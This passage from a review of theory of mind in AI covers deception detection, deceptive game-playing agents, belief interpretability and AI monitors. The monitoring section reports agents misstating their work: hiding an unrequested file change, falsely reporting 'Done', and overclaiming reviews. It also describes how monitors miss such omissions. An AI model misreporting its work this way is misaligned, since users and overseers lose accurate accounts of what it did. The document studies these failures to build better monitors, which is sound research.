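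Outside games, researchers need another way to establish who lied. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two video collections that establish this differently. The first has 121 clips from real trials, and the second has 320 laboratory videos in which people describe someone they like or dislike, sometimes honestly and sometimes lying on instruction. About half the clips in each collection are deceptive.

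| Accuracy in per cent | Trials | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video only | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, video only | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, video and transcript | 63.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o, transcript and labelled examples | 79.6 | 55.7 |
| Small network trained on text, sound and video | 83.5 | 60.4 |

The two vision-language models learned almost nothing from the video. One reason may be their low frame rate, since Qwen2-VL's training used two frames a second, while the small network received ten. LLaVA-NeXT-Video also described one speaker as making minimal hand gestures where human annotators recorded complex ones.

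The high scores on the trial clips are less impressive than they look. A clip in that collection counts as deceptive if the court found the defendant guilty. But a guilty verdict doesn't show that the defendant lied in a particular clip, and the jury may itself have judged the speaker by demeanour. A program could therefore score well by learning what juries find unconvincing. GPT-4o's score also fell to 71.7% when its labelled examples were chosen at random instead of for their similarity to the clip being judged, so part of its success came from resemblances between clips.

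In laboratory studies, researchers know who lied, but the speakers have little reason to fear being caught. Someone who lies because an experimenter asked them to may look quite different from someone who could go to prison, so cues that work in one setting may fail in another.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DeceptionX*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to detect deception in game-show and laboratory videos. The model lists what it sees and hears, reasons about the evidence and gives a verdict. It classified 70.1% of game-show clips correctly and about 61% in each of two laboratory collections. When trained on two of the three collections and tested on the third, it averaged 57.0%. Gemini 3 Pro, without special training, scored 62.1% on the game-show clips and 52% to 53% on the laboratory collections.

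On one laboratory collection, the model's descriptions of what could be seen and heard scored 78.6 out of 100 for matching the reference descriptions, but it judged correctly whether the person was lying only 61.4% of the time. It could describe a shaky voice or an averted gaze as the reference did and still reach the wrong verdict.

People aren't much better at detecting lies. Miah and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo that found people were about 54% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Some recordings can be harder to judge than others, so this doesn't show that any particular model matches people. But it suggests that demeanour often contains little usable information about lying, in which case better visual perception would help models only slightly.

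Models may also repeat popular beliefs about how liars behave. Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in 16 of its explanations for the laboratory videos and called the speaker deceptive every time. But honest people are often vague in conversation, and 11 of the 16 speakers were telling the truth.

### Agents that mislead through movement

Researchers can also have models play these games. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MineAmongUs, a version of the game Among Us set in Minecraft. Two of the eight agents are secretly imposters, who try to eliminate the others without being noticed. The other six, called crewmates, have jobs to finish and can vote to remove a suspect. The agents can talk only in meetings, so between meetings an imposter can mislead the others only through its actions, such as pretending to work.

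The researchers defined 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour, 11 non-verbal and 12 verbal, and a language model labelled them in the game records. Each imposter also wrote a private note about the purpose of its actions, which the labelling model could use to distinguish an agent pretending to work from one merely standing nearby.

In the first experiment, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B played 192 games. Attacking when no witness was near had the strongest correlation with an imposter win (0.43), followed by leaving the scene afterwards (0.41). The strongest correlation for any verbal behaviour was 0.21. Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributed more to winning than verbal deception.

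These correlations don't establish that. Imposters win by eliminating crewmates, so a count of successful attacks will correlate with wins whether or not the attacks fooled anyone. The researchers acknowledge that some of the behaviour may reflect general skill at the game. What players said was also unlikely to decide the outcome. The crewmates won 105 games, but only seven by voting out the imposters. They won the other 98 by finishing their jobs first.

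Pretending to work is a clearer case of deception, but the evidence that it helps imposters win is mixed. In the first experiment, it had almost no correlation with winning (−0.07). A second experiment compared 12 models, and the researchers analysed the three best and three worst imposters in detail. The correlation across those six was 0.72, but six models chosen from the two extremes are not enough to establish a link. Kimi K2.5, the second-best imposter, relied more on false claims in meetings and still won 67% of its games in that role.

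The agents saw the game through first-person images, but they also received a text record of where each player was last seen. When the researchers limited imposters to what was in view, the imposters eliminated nobody in ten games. The main results therefore show that the agents can plan deceptive movement when given everyone's location in text, but provide little evidence about whether they could have followed the other players by sight.

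### Signals that the other agent doesn't use

*Belief Without Behavior*, also from August 2026, reports much weaker non-verbal behaviour. In its game, one agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward and has to lead another agent to either that box or the empty one, depending on the condition. Over ten rounds, the agents can move, turn and change their facial expressions, and they speak in every third round. The second agent's final position determines which box opens.

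*Belief Without Behavior* gives the number of models tested as 13 in some places and 16 in others. Eleven are vision-language models, all open-weight and with at most 14 billion parameters. Each model played 200 trials. Most did not send coherent signals, such as moving and looking towards the same box. InternVL3.5-14B did when it was supposed to help, but the second agent's choice was unrelated to those signals. Several models chose the same box in most trials, wherever the reward was. Telling models to consider the other agent's beliefs made no reliable difference.

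One system, PCM-LLM, did both parts of the task. The researchers included it as a reference, and it has a separate component that represents what the second agent believes. The second agent followed PCM-LLM's signals to the reward when PCM-LLM competed without using this component, but tended to choose the other box when PCM-LLM used it. The researchers interpret this as successful deception. But by their measures, PCM-LLM still moved and looked mostly towards the reward, so the second agent may have chosen the wrong box because it distrusted a rival rather than because it followed a false signal.

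Both papers can be right, partly because they tested different models. MineAmongUs included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are far more capable than the small models in the box game. The smallest model in MineAmongUs, Qwen3.5-9B, tied for the lowest win rate as an imposter.

The games also reward different things, so movement can help an agent win one game even if it communicates nothing in the other. To help or mislead someone in the box game, an agent has to send a signal that the other agent interprets. An imposter who attacks out of sight benefits even if no other agent interprets its movements, and its job is easier if the crewmates are as poor at reading behaviour as the agents in the box game.

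This also limits what an imposter's success shows about theory of mind. To attack when nobody is watching, an agent needs to know who can see it, which is level-1 perspective-taking, but it doesn't need to represent a false belief. The box game tests more directly whether an agent can plant a particular wrong idea in another agent's mind, which requires representing a false belief.

### Signs of lying and knowledge of the speaker

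A program can look for signs that often accompany lies, such as vagueness, pauses and averted eyes, without representing what the speaker knows or wants. To infer a hidden intention, a model has to connect what the speaker knows with what the speaker wants others to believe.

In the Werewolf studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the statements and took the test. It had notes on the night actions when it labelled them, and people who checked a fifth of the novices' statements agreed with 96.6% of its labels. Without the notes, it got only 26.0% of the factual claims right. The 96.6% figure is inflated because it includes the many neutral statements and because the checkers started from Gemini's own labels. An earlier check of a smaller sample found 87.8% agreement. Even so, the gap suggests that Gemini could usually recognise a lie once it knew what the speaker knew, but had trouble working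 that out for itself.

Some of that information may not be in the recordings. If a werewolf tells a consistent story and nobody else saw their role card, even a perfect reasoner would be unsure. A low score can therefore reflect missing evidence as much as poor social reasoning.

To separate the two skills, researchers could show a model a clip of someone saying "I'm a villager", first with a note that the speaker had seen a villager card, then with a note that it was a werewolf card. The face, voice and words would be identical, so a model that relied only on them would give the same answer both times. For the werewolf who says "I don't think Kaelan is a Werewolf", researchers would have to ask what the speaker wants the others to believe, since the usual label for that statement is "neutral".

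## How the models reach their answers and what improves them

A test score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. A model that says Sally will look in the basket may have stored something like "Sally believes the marble is in the basket". It may instead have a general way of detecting when one record of the world no longer matches another, which would work as well for an out-of-date map. Or it may have recognised a familiar kind of story and given the usual answer. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers look at what happens inside the model and change parts of it.

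### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes its input, each layer produces vectors of numbers called activations. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each producing its own short vector.

Probes, the simple classifiers that read the ball's position inside the shell-game models, can also be trained on beliefs. Suppose researchers give a model 200 stories, half with a true belief and half with a false one, and record the output $x$ of one head each time. They then fit the formula

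$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the belief is false, and the fitting procedure chooses the vector $\theta$ and the number $b$. If the probe is usually right about new stories, the head's output contains information that separates the two kinds. That information might only be a cue that accompanies false beliefs, such as the word "leaves", and the model might never use it.

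An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. In patching, researchers replace an attention head's output on one story with its output on another and see whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a vector to the model's activations, such as the average difference between its activations on false-belief and true-belief stories. They need to compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same size, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

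### False beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

The most detailed study of this kind, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), used text. It examined Qwen2.5-14B and, less fully, Gemma-2-27B, both open-weight models from 2024. In one of its stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. In another version, she watches him move it. The question is where she would go to find the truck.

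The researchers wrote matching tasks in which a record can go out of date, as Alice's belief does, but no mind is involved. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. Another uses the programming language Python. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, so `b` keeps the old value when the program changes `a`. The command `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

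Patching between two stories with different answers could carry the answer across, so the researchers paired stories that have the same answer but differ in whether the belief is out of date. For example, the truck might move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing it in one story, and from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches in the other. Alice will go to Elm Avenue in both. If patching a head from the first story into the second makes the model favour Juniper Lane, the head must have carried the information that the belief is out of date, because Juniper Lane was not the answer to either story.

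In Qwen, the heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48. A largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the location itself. When two stories differed in both respects, the sum of each head's two separate effects almost perfectly predicted its combined effect (a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads). Gemma showed the same general pattern.

Most of the heads that detected an outdated belief also detected an outdated photograph or copy. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for code. The researchers then steered 22 of these heads on the belief stories. A vector computed from photographs moved the model's preference towards the other location by 23.2 logits, a vector from beliefs by 20.9, and a vector from code by 15.6. Logits are the scores a model converts into probabilities, and each extra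 logit multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the heads, the effect was at most one logit.

In a further experiment, adding the difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief stories just before the later heads made those heads attend more to the truck's old location, and subtracting it made them attend more to the current one. The earlier heads therefore seem to signal which location the later heads should retrieve.

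Sahin and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on a general mechanism for detecting divergence. Their results count against simple memorisation, because memorising Sally-Anne stories would not explain why a model uses the same heads for Python lists. A more abstract rule, such as "if the record is out of date, name the first place", is harder to exclude because every outdated belief and photograph in the study points to the first place mentioned. In the code tasks, the researchers could separate whether the copy was out of date from where the answer appeared in the text, and the heads' outputs varied with the first and not the second.

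However, on the photograph stories, the vector derived from code had only 23% of the effect of the photographs' own vector, so part of the signal depends on the kind of material. The study also found no heads specialised for beliefs, though this doesn't show that the models have none.

The study also doesn't test the step that is hardest with pictures, working out whether Alice saw the move, because the text includes that information. In related work on text, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a signal for whether one character could observe another's actions. This signal controlled whether the first character's belief was updated to reflect a change. A vision-language model would have to derive that signal from walls, gaze and mirrors.

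### True and false beliefs in a grid world

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, looked for internal representations of belief in models that take video. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos of two agents moving around a simple three-room map, where closed doors block the agents' view. The dataset pairs each false-belief story with a true-belief one.

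The table shows the models' accuracy, in per cent, on questions about one agent's belief when they received seven frames and a written account. The "Steered" rows show accuracy after the researchers' intervention.

| | True belief | False belief | Both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 100 | 6.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, steered | 63.8 | 51.6 | 22.0 |
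| Qwen2-VL | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, steered | 60.4 | 97.4 | 31.2 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |

On GridToM, GPT-4o almost always treated the agent as mistaken, even when the door was open. GPT-4V had made the opposite error in the simulated homes of MMToM-QA. GridToM's layout closely follows the Sally-Anne task, so GPT-4o may have recognised the story and given the standard answer to it. From the video alone, GPT-4o scored 69.6% on true beliefs and 30.4% on false ones, and got both right in 5.6% of pairs. A model that usually gives the same answer to both versions would produce similar scores.

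The researchers searched for beliefs inside LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL by giving each model a story with a statement about what the agent believed, then training a probe on each attention head to tell correct statements from incorrect ones. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video, many heads from the middle layers onwards separated the two well, but heads in the first layers did not. The outputs of the best heads also formed distinct clusters for true and false beliefs. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent different perspectives. But the models also had the written account, so the probes don't show that the models worked out from the video what each agent could see.

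For steering, the researchers chose the heads with the most accurate probes and moved their outputs in the direction that the probes associated with a correct belief:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $x$ is a head's output, $\theta$ is the probe's direction, $\sigma$ is the usual spread of outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

With steering, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score for getting both questions in a pair right rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had always given the same answer would improve about this much if steering only made it answer at random. The other two scores suggest that steering did more. If all three scores come from the same run, the steered model got both questions wrong in only 7% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

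It is unclear whether they do. If Qwen2-VL scored 60.4% on true beliefs and 97.4% on false ones, it must have got at least 57.8% of pairs entirely right, but the reported figure is 31.2%. These figures may come from different steering strengths. Either way, both models remained far below people, who got nearly every pair right.

### Steering a model that watches everyday video

Several of the same researchers applied the idea to natural video in *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their method, VisionToM, leaves the model's weights unchanged. They tested it on EgoToM, whose questions cover what a camera wearer wants, believes and will do next.

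The method corrects both how the model looks at the video and how it reasons about it. For the first correction, the researchers slightly alter the pixels in a way calculated to make the model answer wrongly. They then average the difference between each attention head's output on the clean video and on the altered one, which gives a direction towards using the video properly.

The second correction is based on comparing the head's outputs for the correct and wrong answers while keeping the video the same. Answers can be wrong in different ways, so a program sorts the wrong answers' activations into two to 15 clusters. A small network for each cluster then learns what to add to a wrong answer's activations to make them resemble the correct answer's.

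Probes identify the heads that respond most to each kind of difference. The heads sensitive to the altered pixels are spread through many layers, while those that best separate correct from incorrect answers are mostly in the middle layers. For each new question, the program finds the cluster nearest to the model's activations and adds both corrections to the chosen heads.

The researchers used 30% of the questions to compute the corrections and tested the models on the other 70%. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 33% on goals and 25% on beliefs and actions.

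| | Goal | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, unchanged | 61.5 | 38.9 | 24.0 |
| Visual correction only | 73.2 | 39.2 | 25.3 |
| Reasoning correction only | 72.6 | 45.3 | 29.0 |
| Both corrections | 74.5 | 45.3 | 29.7 |
| Random vector | 62.1 | 39.2 | 25.4 |
| Both corrections, reversed | 50.6 | 20.6 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, unchanged | 86.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| Both corrections | 88.9 | 42.0 | 37.6 |

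The direction of the correction vectors mattered. In the control tests, random vectors hardly changed the scores, and reversed vectors lowered them sharply. The visual correction, which makes the model use the picture more, helped LLaVA-NeXT-Video identify goals but barely changed its score on beliefs.

The gains on beliefs were modest. If a third of the test questions were about beliefs, a gain of 6.4 points is about 15 more correct answers. Both models stayed well below the human score of about 70%.

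The reasoning correction might also rely on differences in style between EgoToM's correct and wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the two groups from different amounts of information, so their styles may differ, and a method that learns from one part of the benchmark could use that difference on the rest. But the corrections improved the answers that models gave in their own words too, which is some evidence against this explanation. According to two language-model judges, the share of answers about beliefs that were both true and informative rose from 19.2% to 30.8% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 23.7% to 27.9% for Qwen2.5-VL.

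### Stating what a character doesn't know

Developers can also have the model write down what each character knows, without changing its activations. Earlier prompting methods had a model delete every event that a character missed and answer from what was left. This prevents the model from confusing the character's knowledge with its own, but the model can mistakenly delete something the character did see.

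Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, do the opposite with written stories. They prompt the model to explain what the character knows and doesn't know, then to reason step by step. In one story, Liam leaves the front yard, and Owen then moves a radish from a crate to a bottle. GPT-3.5 wrote that Liam "does not know about this event" and correctly answered that he would look for the radish in the crate.

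The table shows percentage accuracy on false-belief questions from three text benchmarks. BigToM has short natural stories, ToMi has stories built from templates, and FANToM has conversations that people leave and rejoin.

| | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 88.6 | 80.2 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 90.2 | 83.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o, deleting missed events | 91.5 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
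| GPT-4o, PICTURE | 96.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, chain of thought | 73.3 | 72.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, PICTURE | 95.0 | 85.3 | 67.1 |

In a sample of 50 ToMi questions, GPT-3.5 with the deletion method in 18% of cases treated an event the character had missed as known to them, and in 30% treated an event they had seen as unknown to them. With PICTURE, these errors fell to 2% and 6%. In most of the remaining failures that Jeon and Lee examined, the model first got the character's perspective wrong, for instance by confusing the order in which people left and objects moved.

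In the Director Task, a similar statement helped the GPT models avoid the hidden block. The researchers supplied that statement, whereas PICTURE has the model produce its own. A prompt like PICTURE's may help much less with video, where perception is often the weak point.

### From a mistaken belief to an action

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses 590 scenarios in simulated homes to test whether a household robot can recognise a false belief and act on it. In one, Alice leaves an apple on the table, David puts it in the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. The robot should infer that she is looking for the apple and thinks it is on the table, then fetch it from the fridge.

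The model has to write, in order, what it perceives, what it and the person believe, its goal, its intention, its decision, and the actions it will take. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples in this format, then used reinforcement learning to reward steps that matched the reference solution in content and order.

The trained model produced 15.4% of the reference actions, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4o, 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.2% for Qwen before training. The format itself may have helped a little, since GPT-4o's score was only 0.8% when it went straight to a decision and 0.9% when it reasoned in its usual way.

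These scores are a poor measure of how useful the robot would be. People produced only 26.3% of the reference actions, presumably because there are many sensible ways to return an apple. The trained model was trained on 80% of the same collection, so part of its lead over GPT-4o probably comes from learning how the annotators wrote their solutions. It even scored higher than people on one measure of similarity to the reference decisions.

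### Simulating minds along with objects

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) used the term "mental world model" for an agent's separate model of what its users or other agents think. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for predicting what someone will do. Its opening example is close to the Sally-Anne task. Someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away, and a system that tracks only objects wrongly predicts that she will go to the cabinet.

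Their system keeps a physical state $s^{\text{phy}}$ and a mental state $s^{\text{ment}}$, and updates both after each action:

$$P(s^{\text{phy}}_{t+1} \mid s^{\text{phy}}_t, s^{\text{ment}}_t, a^{\text{phy}}_t), \qquad P(s^{\text{ment}}_{t+1} \mid s^{\text{phy}}_t, s^{\text{ment}}_t, a^{\text{phy}}_t, a^{\text{ment}}_t)$$

Here $a^{\text{phy}}$ is what a person visibly does and $a^{\text{ment}}$ is the decision behind it. Suppose Alice has hidden Bob's present in a closet and he is looking for it in the living room. She decides to mislead him and points him towards the kitchen. In the next physical state, Bob is in the kitchen and the present is still in the closet. In the next mental state, he thinks the present may be in the kitchen and she thinks the surprise is safe.

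A language model carries out each stage without extra training. It first describes the scene and everyone's mental states, then works out what the person can see and infer. For each action the person might take, it predicts how the scene and everyone's mental states would change, and judges whether the action is physically possible, consistent with the person's mental state and socially appropriate. A fixed rule then selects one of the actions. This method predicts actions from beliefs, whereas inverse planning infers beliefs from actions.

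Fei and Zhao tested eight language models on hand-made scenarios in text, images and video with sound. All eight predicted people's decisions best with the full system and did worse without the mental state, especially in scenes between people. When the researchers replaced the output of individual stages with the correct answer, they found that most of the remaining gap between the models and people came from predicting how the physical and mental states would change. The scenarios come with annotated mental states, so they suit a system that writes such states down. The system's success doesn't show that the models track these states unaided.

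### Two readings of a general mechanism

If the mechanism that detects Alice's false belief also detects an outdated photograph, it may not be theory of mind. Unlike a photograph, Alice has desires, can be told she is wrong and acts on her beliefs. A model that represents her belief only as an outdated record of the scene could pass the Sally-Anne task and still fail to predict what she will do when she finds the truck gone.

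Brain imaging offers some support for this reading. Sahin and colleagues cite studies in which the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the human brain, responded much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs. Many researchers take this to mean that people have machinery dedicated to thinking about other minds. The two language models showed no such division.

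Alternatively, human theory of mind may also consist largely of general abilities. Some researchers dispute the brain evidence, and Callejas and colleagues asked in 2011 whether the comparison with photographs actually measures working memory. Jeon and Lee point to research linking children's theory of mind with inhibitory control, the general ability to hold back a response to something irrelevant. A child needs it to avoid naming the place where the marble really is. If human theory of mind depends on general abilities like this, finding a general mechanism in a model doesn't show that the model lacks theory of mind.

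Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind largely because they haven't settled whether a model should match human behaviour or the computations behind it. In the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, editors Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) also consider it unresolved whether the causes of theory of mind in living things matter for artificial systems. Someone who cares only about behaviour can accept any mechanism that keeps giving correct answers in new situations.

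Sahin and colleagues propose testing this with stories such as one in which Alice and Bob hold different false beliefs about which of three places an object is in. A single signal meaning "out of date" is enough when there is one character and two places, but here the model has to keep track of whose belief is whose. They also suggest stories in which a character sees an object move and is later told, wrongly, that it is back in its old place. If the same heads handled these stories by working with other heads that distinguish the characters, that would support the second reading. The first reading would gain support if the models failed whenever a person's belief was not simply an old record of the scene, as a photograph is.

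Researchers could also test the models by disabling attention heads. If disabling some heads ruined answers about beliefs but left answers about photographs and code intact, the models would have components specific to beliefs after all. For vision-language models, researchers could take the vector for an outdated belief from written stories and add it while the model processes a video in which Sally sees Anne move the marble. If the model then answered that Sally would look in the basket, it would be using at least part of the same mechanism for text and video.

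## Using such models to watch agents and people

Developers and shops already use vision-language models as monitors, which watch the behaviour of an AI agent or a person and flag what looks wrong. The visible act, such as changing a file or putting a hand in a pocket, is often harmless in itself. To judge it, the monitor may have to infer whether someone else failed to notice it, what that person now wrongly believes, and whether the agent or person who acted intended this.

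Suppose an agent deletes a backup without being asked. The screen shows the same deletion whether or not the agent tells the user, and whatever its reason for staying silent. If it tells the user, the user can restore the backup. If it says nothing, the user still believes the backup exists and may take a risk by relying on it. If it stays silent to preserve that belief, it has deceived the user.

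### A changed file that the report leaves out

A computer-using agent works by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Say a user asks one to add the March sales to a spreadsheet, and the recording of its work has 120 screenshots. The 64th shows that the agent has opened the annual budget by mistake and typed over a formula. The agent then saves the budget, opens the right file, enters the sales and reports, "I have added the March sales," without mentioning the budget.

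The report is accurate but omits the change to the budget. To find the problem, a monitor has to detect that change and recognise that the request didn't cover it. It then has to consider what the user has seen. The user reads the report but doesn't watch the screen, so the user presumably believes that the budget is unchanged, just as Sally believes that her marble is still where she left it.

The agent's intention is harder to infer. The agent may not have noticed that it had the wrong file open, may have thought the change too minor to mention, or may have hidden it. If a later screenshot shows the agent returning to the damaged cell and closing the file without repairing it, it probably knew about the damage. But the monitor can alert the user before settling this, because the user needs to know about the budget either way. Intention matters more when the user decides whether to keep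 trusting the agent.

Misleading reports by coding agents are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code to the wrong branch of the project and reported "Done". The report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, agents misstated what they had done in 10.3% of cases. That is a share of reported failures, so it doesn't show how often agents do this overall.

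In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked whether their reports overstated what they had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the report misled the user by claiming a full review or not mentioning the unread files.

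Models differed in how they misled. In its incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review 59% of the time and never simply failed to mention the gap. Grok-4.6 failed to mention it 66% of the time and made a false claim 10% of the time. A monitor that checks each statement in a report against the record would catch the false claims but miss the omissions. To catch those, it has to predict what the user will believe after reading the report.

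Smyth and colleagues used text logs and did not judge intent. Much of this monitoring therefore needs neither vision nor a full theory of mind. Screenshots matter when the log records only clicks and keystrokes, as it may for the spreadsheet.

### Judging recordings of computer use

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge long screen recordings, with a median length of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of slightly different instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, so a recording of competent work no longer matched its request.

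The table shows results in per cent for the harder of the two test sets, published in October 2026. Detection is the share of mismatched runs that the model rejected, and false alarms are the share of valid runs that it failed to accept. With tools, the model chose which screenshots to open. Otherwise, it received the whole recording at once.

| | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 90.0 | 28.2 |
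| GPT-5.5, whole recording | 80.7 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 89.7 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 75.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 65.4 | 24.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole recording | 61.5 | 6.2 |

The models that caught the most bad runs also rejected many good ones. The runs in this set are unusually hard because the researchers chose ones that three other models often misjudged. On the easier set, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 94.6% across good and bad runs.

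The overwritten budget would count as a side effect, because the agent did what the user asked but also did something unwanted. Models seldom identified side effects as such. GPT-5.5 did best, at 24.1%. This understates how many it caught, since a model got no credit if it rejected the run for a different reason. But models did accept some runs with side effects. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, accepted a run that GPT-5.5 rejected, in which the agent posted to an all-staff channel without being asked.

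A monitor also needs most of the recording. When Lù and colleagues gave a monitor only the instruction and the final screenshot, its accuracy was 49.1%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy was 57.7% when they gave it the instruction and the action log but no screenshots.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, improved on earlier judges by dividing the work into steps. Their program first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the program relies on the screenshot. A separate pass checks for side effects, because a list written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do wrong.

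This program marked 1% to 8% of failed runs as successful, while two older judges did so for at least 22% and 45%. The researchers call these errors false positives, but they would be misses for a monitor meant to catch failures. The new program runs on GPT-5.2 and the older judges used GPT-4o and o4-mini, so the newer model may account for some of the improvement.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) also has a model summarise each step of a run and check the agent's claims against the screenshots. A monitor that accepts the agent's account without checking it may end up with the same false belief as the user.

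The people in Lù and colleagues' recordings were doing honest work and not trying to hide anything, so the detection rates may be lower for an agent that conceals what it does.

### Judging robots on video

For robots, most studies test only whether a monitor can tell what happened. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) contains 2,197 recorded attempts at tasks such as picking up objects or assembling parts. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing would score 0.50. On a set of assembly tasks that depend on precise contact between parts, no model scored above 0.60.

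The models did well when they could judge the result from which object had moved, but badly when they had to see whether a peg had gone fully into its hole, a detail that may occupy only a few dozen pixels. When the picture was ambiguous, they tended to report success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the important area raised Gemini's score by about two percentage points.

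*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) asked models to classify the outcome of a robot's attempt, including the kind of failure. No model scored above about 63% for any of the three robot control systems tested. Gemini 3.1 reported contact in more than half of the attempts where the gripper touched nothing. If a monitor reports events that didn't happen, people or agents could be falsely accused.

### A shopper and a pocket

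Shop cameras pose a harder problem than agents' screens because shoppers write no reports and the camera can't show their reasoning. Suppose a woman takes a lipstick from a shelf, glances towards the till and puts it in her coat pocket. The cashier doesn't see this and falsely believes that she has only the items in her basket. The belief would also be false if she had pocketed the lipstick because her hands were full and she meant to pay for it. She could have glanced at the till to see whether the cashier was watching or how long the queue was.

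If a shopper who has pocketed a lipstick leaves without paying, theft becomes much more likely, though she may have forgotten to pay. A monitor that raises the alarm when she pockets it has to predict whether she will pay. It also has to keep track of whether the lipstick came from the shelf or her handbag, and the models tested on everyday video in VSTAT were poor at tracking such details.

Yagersew (2026), in *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models*, describes a system that avoids most of these inferences. Simple programs monitor everyone and call a vision-language model only when a person has stayed for at least three seconds and shown a further sign, such as moving a hand towards the body. The model receives five frames and a prompt that lists visible actions, such as putting items into pockets or under clothing, instead of a question about whether the person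 is stealing. It can therefore report that someone hid an item without inferring what the cashier believes or what the shopper intends.

Yagersew tested the vision-language model Qwen3.6-Plus on 169 staged clips. It flagged 51 of 86 thefts (59.3%) and 6 of 83 normal clips (7.2%). The model saw evenly spaced frames and missed some thefts because the item disappeared between two of them. Yagersew expects better detection in a shop, where simple programs would choose which moment the model examines, but the test didn't include those programs. The normal clips show people walking around or inspecting goods, so the false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how often the model would flag shoppers who put their own phone in a pocket.

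Other studies test whether models can detect any unusual behaviour. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on surveillance clips of one to three seconds. With one prompt, the model detected only 4.5% of the abnormal three-second clips, though all of its alarms were correct. When the prompt also named the kinds of abnormal behaviour in the dataset, it detected 53.3%, and 81.2% of its alarms were correct. This was the best balance between detection and correct alarms that the researchers achieved. They tested only this small model, which was already old by the end of 2026.

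Older methods have a different weakness. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) tested programs that use general image features, rather than a vision-language model, to learn what normal footage looks like and flag whatever differs from it. They worked moderately well on footage from the dataset they had learned from, but did no better than guessing on footage from other datasets. With the threshold set to catch 90% of abnormal frames, the median false-alarm rate was 31,931 frames an hour, out of 36,000 at ten frames a second, so such a program would flag nearly everything. A usable system would merge alarms from neighbouring frames, but that wouldn't help it tell normal frames from abnormal ones.

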